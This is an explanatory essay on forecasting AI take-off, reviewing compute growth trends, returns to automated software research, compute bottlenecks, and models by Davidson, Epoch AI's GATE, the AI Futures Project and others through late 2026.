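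Suppose compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year. On a logarithmic scale, its growth rate has halved. The growth rate of the time horizon also halves, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model by comparing different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons within each group of results, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope implies that, with the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, two families are a small sample, and gains levelled off slightly among the largest models.

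Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection that its compute spending will grow at close to the past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In their forecast, AI can complete tasks that take people a month with 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

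The delays would be longer if the levelling off were real. In a version of the model that includes it, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon at 50% success by seven years, compared with two years in the main version. Readers who saw only the main forecast would underestimate the slow tail.

The model rules out by assumption a software-only take-off, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. Experimental compute is the model's only input to algorithmic progress, so a million extra AI researchers would not speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say the forecast applies only until such a take-off begins, if it ever does.

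If human researchers are included in the model, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main version. This small difference is reassuring about the estimates for slowdowns, but it reveals little about unusually fast progress, because the number of human researchers does not rise as AI improves.

### Growth rates in late 2026

Estimates of compute growth now differ widely depending on what they measure. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models is growing by a factor of five each year, with a 90% interval of four to six. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger undisclosed runs may exist, since leading developers have been publishing fewer details about training.

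The supply of hardware is growing more slowly. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023, according to Epoch AI, it was growing roughly sixfold a year. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant.

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity was growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The newer figure of 2.5 is below that interval. The estimates do not contradict each other, because the earlier one covers growth since 2022 and includes the surge of 2023. But the choice between them matters for a forecast, because over four years an annual factor of 2.5 multiplies compute by 39, and a factor of 3.3 multiplies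 it by 119.

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while the largest runs use a rising share of that supply. If training compute grows fivefold a year and chip supply grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year. According to *AI in 2030*, a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it was in progress. If the share kept doubling from there, a single run would need all the AI chips in the world after a little over five years. Growth in training compute would have to slow well before then, unless chip production sped up.

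Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown, but that their growth will depend more closely on global compute production once they hold a much larger share. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so faster production would require dramatic economic changes.

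Electricity has kept pace with AI chips so far. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 GW in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is about 2.3 times a year, close to the growth in chips.

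Algorithmic progress is much less certain. Whitfill and colleagues use their time horizon model to estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. Over four years, the low end gives a 14-fold gain and the high end a gain of almost two million-fold. The interval is wide partly because the estimate relies on the same two model families as their test.

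Part of the disagreement is about what counts as algorithmic progress. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, is about how quickly the cost of matching an existing level of AI performance falls. One commenter reads some of its results as a 16- to 26-fold fall in cost each year, and thinks this is too high for catch-up progress but that the common estimate of 3 is too low. Developers can catch up cheaply by training a small model on a stronger model's output, so a high catch-up rate does not mean that the frontier is advancing as fast.

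### Can progress accelerate in these forecasts?

A forecast of dates can cover a very wide range without containing any acceleration, like the nine steady paths. In 2023, Epoch AI published a Monte Carlo model of when developers might train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Each run draws values for spending, hardware, algorithmic progress and the effective compute that such a system needs. In the model, transformative AI arrives in the first year when the available effective compute exceeds that requirement.

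The median date was 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. Much of the uncertainty is about the requirement itself. To estimate it, the researchers asked how many tokens of text a judge would need to read to tell a model's scientific writing from an expert's, and their 80% interval ran from 2,000 to 222,000.

The slow tail also reflects limits on growth. Each run caps the share of the world economy that can go to one training run and the total gain available from better algorithms. As a run approaches a cap, growth slows according to the formula

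κ(v, l) = l × (1 − exp(−v / l))

where v is the level that uncapped growth would reach and l is the cap. When v is small, the formula barely changes it, but the result can never exceed l. When uncapped growth would just reach the cap, the formula gives only 63% of it.

The model has no corresponding formula that speeds growth up. A run produces an early date when it draws a low requirement or high growth rates. The simulation does not show how quickly AI improves after that date, so its 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030 is not a probability of a fast take-off.

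None of the forecasts in the table lets better AI speed up the research that produces it, although models with that feedback do exist.

| Forecast | What it varies | What it holds fixed or leaves out | Is acceleration possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 | Growth in total compute, around a median of 4.1 times a year | Almost any chance of growth at the historical rate of 6.3 | Only by chance, if growth rates vary between years |
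| Epoch AI, model counts | Investment, number of models and crowding near the frontier between scenarios; hardware, run length and compute distribution within them | Algorithmic progress, data limits, regulation and a fall in investment | Yes, through spending, until power limits slow it |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Very little; it extends current trends and discusses possible departures | Steady growth in compute, with algorithms developing alongside it | Discussed as a risk, but outside the projection |
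| Whitfill and colleagues | The path of compute, and whether returns to compute decline | Algorithmic progress limited by experimental compute | Only if compute growth accelerates |
| Epoch AI, 2023 date forecast | Spending, hardware, algorithms and the compute required | Growth trends that continue until they approach a cap | No feedback from AI to research; the caps only slow growth |

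## What would a fast take-off require?

A fast take-off requires AI to speed up AI research, and to keep doing so as discoveries become harder. The mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965, reasoning that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual task. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that the argument depends on repeating this step, with each system designing a more capable successor.

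*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI could do all the research without causing the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good thought would unquestionably follow. Each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that progress slows down. The paper looks for the conditions under which progress accelerates without more human researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

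### When does progress accelerate?

Economists approach this question with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant, the equation is

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, extra effort helps less, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly discoveries become harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of research produces.

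With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to software research, so the threshold is r = 1. When r is above 1, doubling the cumulative research input more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than enough AI researchers for the next doubling.

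As an example, take β = 1 and a first doubling of six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, that factor is about 0.87, so the doublings take 6 months, 5.2 months, 4.5 months and so on. These times add up to

6 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months

As with the OECD's accelerating curve, infinitely many doublings would fit into that time if nothing limited progress. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress continues but keeps slowing.

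| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 449 months | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 121 months | No limit |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 70 months | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 60 months | No limit |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 52 months | 176 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 35 months | 46 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months |

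A small error in r makes little difference when r is far from 1. Whether r is 1.9 or 2.1, all the doublings fit into 11 to 13 months. But when r is near 1, an error of the same size can change the outcome. At 0.9 progress slows indefinitely, while at 1.1 all the doublings fit into about 90 months. A forecaster who could measure r only to within 0.1 would therefore know the outcome if r were near 2, but not if it were near 1.

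Even so, paths on either side of the threshold look alike at first. With r at 0.95, the second doubling takes 6.2 months, and with r at 1.05, it takes 5.8 months. Officials watching noisy data could not tell for years which path they were on.

A value of r above 1 also does not guarantee a fast take-off, because the starting speed matters. If automation cut the first doubling from six months to one, every time in the table would fall to a sixth. Software would then become 1,000 times more efficient in about 20 months even at r = 0.8, with each doubling slower than the last. Classifying the runs in a scenario ensemble only by whether r exceeded 1 would count this as a slow outcome.

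### What past software progress shows

When software improves and research effort grows at steady rates, researchers can estimate r by dividing the first rate by the second. Erdil and colleagues show how far this shortcut can mislead in their study of Stockfish, a chess program.

In the estimate for chess, efficiency was measured by how much less computing the Stockfish engine needed to play at a given strength, and research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut of dividing the first rate by the second gives r ≈ 2.4. But neither series grew steadily, and a statistical model that allowed for jumps put r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate for chess is therefore well above the threshold of 1 with the first method and slightly below it with the second.

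Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement for each of four other kinds of software, which they compared with the number of people publishing in the field. The four include SAT solvers, which are programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under fixed constraints.

| Software | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
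|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. With so little data, the results also depend on the starting assumptions. Before looking at the data, the researchers assumed a very wide distribution for r, with a median of 1.

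Software still looks unusual compared with the wider economy. Erdil and colleagues applied their method to productivity in the whole US economy and estimated r at about 0.25, though they found only weak evidence that more researchers raised productivity at all.

A newer comparison, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), includes an estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. Tadepalli's own central estimate for AI is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses about 1.25 by default but allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in one of the exponents behind that value.

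These numbers could be too high for a take-off on fixed hardware. AI companies have hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. A study that counts only researchers credits them with progress that came partly from extra computing power, and so overstates what more researchers could achieve without it.

### If people still do some of the work

The equation also assumes that enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

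He instead divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. A lasting acceleration needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more tasks.

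The tasks that still need humans limit research less if extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks and has unlimited compute. If no task can make up for another, research output can rise to at most ten times what people produce alone. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, which allows some substitution, the limit is about 370 times. A few remaining human tasks would therefore rule out a permanent acceleration, but might still allow a very large temporary one.

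Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and both must exceed 1. The 1.07 above is the return for efficiency. For capability, he gets 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 Monte Carlo draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input distributions to span the published evidence.

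The 49% depends mostly on one disputed input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced a lasting acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of this rate, and using only the one he considers most relevant would raise the central return from 1.07 to 1.36.

Tadepalli's capability estimate relies on a stronger assumption, that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He uses the lengths of 96 METR test tasks to estimate how much research remains for people. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. But research tasks can be difficult for reasons other than length. Choosing a promising question, for example, may take an hour and still require judgement that AI lacks.

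### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

The main objection to a take-off on fixed hardware is that research requires experiments, which need compute. Without more chips, extra AI researchers might only produce more untested ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add compute for experiments to the growth equation. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace compute:

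- If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing better experiments. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is r × (1 − γ) > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research. With a weight of one half, r has to exceed 2. Of the central estimates above, only the one for SAT solvers does.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can accelerate only if discoveries become easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

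Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by looking at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so a large shift towards compute would suggest that the companies could easily replace researchers with compute. When they counted all research compute, they found σ = 2.58, which means researchers and compute are good substitutes.

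They then counted how many experiments the companies could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models kept growing, so the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even as compute became cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

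The same 27 observations allow a take-off under one reasonable assumption and practically rule it out under another, and we can't tell from the data which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant from year to year. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

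The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. The two figures don't count exactly the same things, but they differ on which use was larger. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

One reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from models a thousandth of the largest size carried over reliably, researchers could run 1,000 times as many useful tests on the same chips. But this gain would happen only once, and compute would then limit progress again. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to become steadily better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

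But some discoveries may only work in large runs, which would support the objection. The earlier finding that 88% of measured efficiency gains depend on scale is evidence for this. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop improving AI until developers have more training compute. They also suggest that the problem might be smaller than history implies, because companies expected to keep building larger models and so had little incentive to look for algorithms that work well without more compute. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have that incentive.

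AI could also earn the money to buy more chips. One version of Cunningham and colleagues' model includes this loop, in which better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for more compute, and more compute produces better AI. Progress could then accelerate even if the software feedback was too weak by itself, but they expect this process to be slower because companies have to make the chips and build the data centres. Political opposition can also get in the way. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects.

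### Physical experiments, data and diminishing returns

Some research can't go faster than physical processes allow, such as a drug trial that has to wait for patients to respond, however clever the researchers are. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents searching for useful discoveries. An agent that always picked the best available idea took about 95 times longer with physical tests than with digital ones.

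That result mostly reflects Luuk's choice to make each physical test 100 times slower, though it does illustrate that choosing better ideas cannot shorten the tests themselves. But software research is largely digital, as he acknowledges, so this limit is a weak objection to rapid progress in AI software. It is a stronger objection to the idea that the rest of the economy would keep up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up research enormously, but with less dramatic progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics.

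Data could also hold back some abilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of these gains, such as those from filtering bad text out of a training set, may be available only once. Other data is easier to expand, and AI could help design new exercises for training its successors. This training works best when a program can check the answers, so AI might improve much faster at programming and mathematics than at other work.

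The exponent β already accounts for discoveries becoming harder, but the equation keeps β constant. Cunningham and colleagues explain why returns might suddenly get worse. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Progress on one part of a system can also leave another part as the bottleneck. Suppose training involves two steps that each cost $1 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total from $2 million to $1.1 million, and even making it free would only cut the total to $1 million.

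Progress could then accelerate for a while and stall. AI might get past the stall by learning to improve the other step, but the growth equation doesn't guarantee this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that accelerating growth in nature usually meets some limit and bends into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows when this would happen in AI research. A limit that takes effect after a thousandfold gain would prevent infinite growth but still allow a fast take-off.

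### How strong is the feedback now?

AI already does a large amount of work inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures, collected by Cunningham and colleagues, show that companies find AI useful for research, but producing more code and using more compute does not necessarily mean making discoveries faster.

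Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development is automated. Tadepalli describes how the company sorted this work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its AI system, led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

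Even an exact measure of the share of research work done by AI would not show how much faster research is going. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only a third faster. The gain could be larger if AI also helped with the remaining work, or smaller if people spent much of their time checking its results.

In a METR survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, the company's staff reported roughly fourfold gains. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they use it to test whether the feedback could already sustain itself.

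Their test measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the score from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which corresponds to a return to research of 1. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

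Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, their productivity rose about 9% per point. A rise of 15% per point would have required AI to make them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

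That conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of ten each year, rather than three. The table applies their formula to both rates and to two possible productivity gains. A result above 1 means progress would sustain its own acceleration.

| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 10× a year |
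|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the largest reported productivity gain and the fastest algorithmic progress passes the threshold. Both numbers may be too high. The productivity figure comes from the companies' own staff, and it describes engineering work, which is only part of research. The calculation also assumes that experiments and other inputs do not become bottlenecks.

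However, the 9% is an average over a period when AI went from helping modestly with coding to doing whole research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point has been growing, so the latest models may add more than the average. They want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide spending between staff and compute, and how much AI contributes to new discoveries. Until then, outsiders could miss when the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself.

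## What do models that include AI-driven research say about take-off?

Several researchers have built models in which better AI speeds up AI research. A typical take-off lasts about three years in one well-known estimate and about 18 months in a more recent one. The two estimates measure from different starting points, so comparing the durations alone reveals little about which one implies faster progress.

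### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. AI could "readily" automate a task if companies that made it a priority could profitably switch within a year, and if there were enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the work.

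The 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson says, but it marks a large change. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that paid for human labour, so AI that did a fifth of the work would be worth around $10 trillion a year.

Davidson first estimated how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can do every task than AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how quickly developers would cross that gap, using

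effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

He began with a simple calculation and added complications.

| Version of the estimate | Length of take-off |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with people doing all the research | 8 years |
| Full model, with people doing all the research | About 12 years |
| Full model, with AI doing a growing share of the research | About 5 years |
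| Median of the Monte Carlo simulation | About 3 years |

In the simple calculation, effective compute roughly triples each year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. The full model has more bottlenecks, which lengthen this to 12 years. Letting AI speed up software research, hardware research and the economy that pays for both then cuts the 12 years to five. The last reduction comes from uncertainty about the inputs. For example, if full automation needs little compute, the gap below it must also be small, so the simulation contains fewer very large gaps than Davidson's best guess suggests.

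Davidson published two distributions for the length of take-off. One used only the simulation runs that reached full automation by 2100, and the other was his personal view.

| Percentile | Simulation | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

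He used his own judgment to adjust the simulated results because the model left out sudden jumps in capability and delays in training and deploying AI. The simulation gave a chance of between 10% and 20% for a take-off within a year, and he put it above 20%.

In many of the simulated take-offs that lasted less than a year, the gap was small, and developers crossed most of it by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. AI improving itself contributed little. If a leading training run uses 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity, as Epoch AI estimated for recent ones, raising that share to 25% would provide ten times as much compute, enough to cross a tenfold gap without any new discovery.

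In other fast runs, AI had already automated much of AI research before it could do 20% of the wider economy's tasks, so the measured take-off began only once progress was already fast. When Davidson instead measured the time AI took to go from 20% to 100% of software and hardware research tasks, the median rose from 2.9 to 4.3 years and the 10th percentile doubled to 1.6 years.

Davidson measured take-off only up to the point where AI matches human professionals. He guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year, because such AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

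### What GATE adds

Epoch AI's *GATE* models how the acceleration is funded in more detail. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximise the total value of consumption over time. The planner can invest in chips, factories and data centres, or in research on hardware and software. These investments increase effective compute, which lets AI do more work. The economy then produces more, and the planner can reinvest part of the gain.

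Compute in this loop can be used to train larger models, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do, or to run more copies, which increases how much work AI does on each of those tasks. The planner has to choose between these uses because both need the same chips.

Adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive. For example, a country that tried to build ten years' worth of data centres in one year would pay far more per building, because it would have to outbid other industries for electricians and transformers. The planner therefore spreads construction over time, even when the eventual returns are very large. Energy limits and tasks that remain hard to automate can slow growth further.

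The default planner also has perfect foresight, which no investor has. In an optional version, the planner is unsure how much compute automation requires and learns from events. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. In another option, investors ignore some of the benefits their research brings to others, so they spend less on it.

Users can also change the returns to research, the amount of compute needed for full automation, and how easily AI's work can replace people's. The default return to software research is above the threshold for acceleration, but other plausible values are below it. A fast run therefore shows what follows from one group of settings and doesn't indicate how likely those settings are.

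Slow scenarios also need careful interpretation. *GATE* leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, so it would understate economic growth if AI stalled but other technologies kept improving. Its assumptions about workers who lose their jobs are also extreme by design, with either all of them moving smoothly to tasks AI cannot do or all of them leaving the workforce permanently.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

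The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. Its forecasting model uses three main milestones:

- Automated Coder: a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
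- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The important change between the first two milestones is in research judgement, which the group calls "research taste". With a fixed supply of chips, a company learns more if it chooses its experiments well. The forecasters estimate that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. In August 2026, their median estimates of the rate at which AI's taste improves as models become more capable were 2.3 for Eli Lifland, 2.69 for Brendan Halstead and 3 for Daniel Kokotajlo. With a higher rate, AI becomes better than people at choosing experiments sooner, which shortens take-off.

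Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive from three measures: METR's time horizon, AI company revenue, and how much AI speeds up coding. They gave the most weight to coding speed. Their simplest version takes the speed-up, subtracts 1 to leave only the gain from AI, and assumes that this gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI had doubled coding speed, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

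log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. The other rows in the table change one input at a time.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2× | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 4× | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | Around May 2030 |

The fourfold speed-up comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.04 is the low end of a METR study. METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Choosing one source over the other moves the date by more than two and a half years, while raising the target from a 20-fold to a 32-fold speed-up delays it by less than four months.

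### One model, three forecasts

All three forecasters use the same model, but each chooses inputs and then adjusts the results for anything it leaves out. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
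| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within five months of one another, while the late ones are four decades apart. Lifland moved his forecast later, partly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and data could be a bottleneck. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident than the model because his three methods had produced similar dates.

Judgement shaped the length of take-off even more directly, because Halstead set limits by hand on both tails of his distribution. The model has no automation of hardware research, so he capped take-off in each run at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each option. These caps would shorten an eight-year take-off in half of the runs. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs to allow for unknown delays.

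The AI Futures Project also changed the model in August so that developers must train a new system before they can benefit from better software. This made take-off somewhat slower.

All of these forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible. The group explicitly adopted this assumption in August, after finding that its earlier forecasts had been unclear about it. The assumption excludes several causes of a slow outcome, such as regulation or an agreement between companies to slow down. If a forecast gave a 50% chance of a milestone by a certain date, and a planner saw a 40% chance that governments would prevent it, the planner's own probability would be 30%.

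### The November 2026 forecast

On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of AI progress at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that progress on well-specified tests was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

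METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this to a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI, which matches 2^0.8. The same calculation for METR's full range gives accelerations of 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold.

Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the runs that matched the new estimate and compared the results with those of several simpler methods.

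| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, matching runs only | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent progress in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The benefit of each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported automation of its research continues on trend | Late 2027 |
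| Productivity gains reported by staff keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

A further method, a small model by Davidson, puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration.

All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, less than a year will separate them.

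Keeping only the matching runs is a reasonable way to learn from new data, but it relies on some of them matching for the right reason. Suppose 300 of 10,000 runs match, most of them because AI's research taste improves very quickly. The filtered forecast will then show taste continuing to improve quickly. If the real cause was a one-off gain from better coding tools, those runs would match by accident and the forecast would show progress that is too fast. When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to show a slower acceleration of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They looked into why the original model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

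### How much does the feedback itself matter?

A smaller model makes the feedback easier to isolate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) measures capability on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In its model, compute doubles every six months. For the same compute, research speeds up as AI improves and is ten times as fast at the end of the scale as at the start. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its pace.

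Take-off lasts 18 months with these settings. The table shows how long it lasts under other assumptions, using Gan's equations and the same initial speed of progress.

| Research productivity at the end, compared with the start | Compute doubles every six months | Compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30 months | 81 months |
| 3 times | 23 months | 49 months |
| 10 times | 18 months | 32 months |
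| 100 times | 12 months | 17 months |

Removing the feedback loop adds only a year to take-off if compute keeps growing. Stopping the growth in compute adds slightly more, extending an 18-month take-off to 32 months. A short take-off is therefore poor evidence of a strong feedback loop if the model is also built on rapid growth in compute and fast initial progress.

But most of the change comes late. After 12 of the 18 months, capability has moved only 29% of the way up the scale, and the top half takes about three months. A government that waited for half of the change would have little time to respond.

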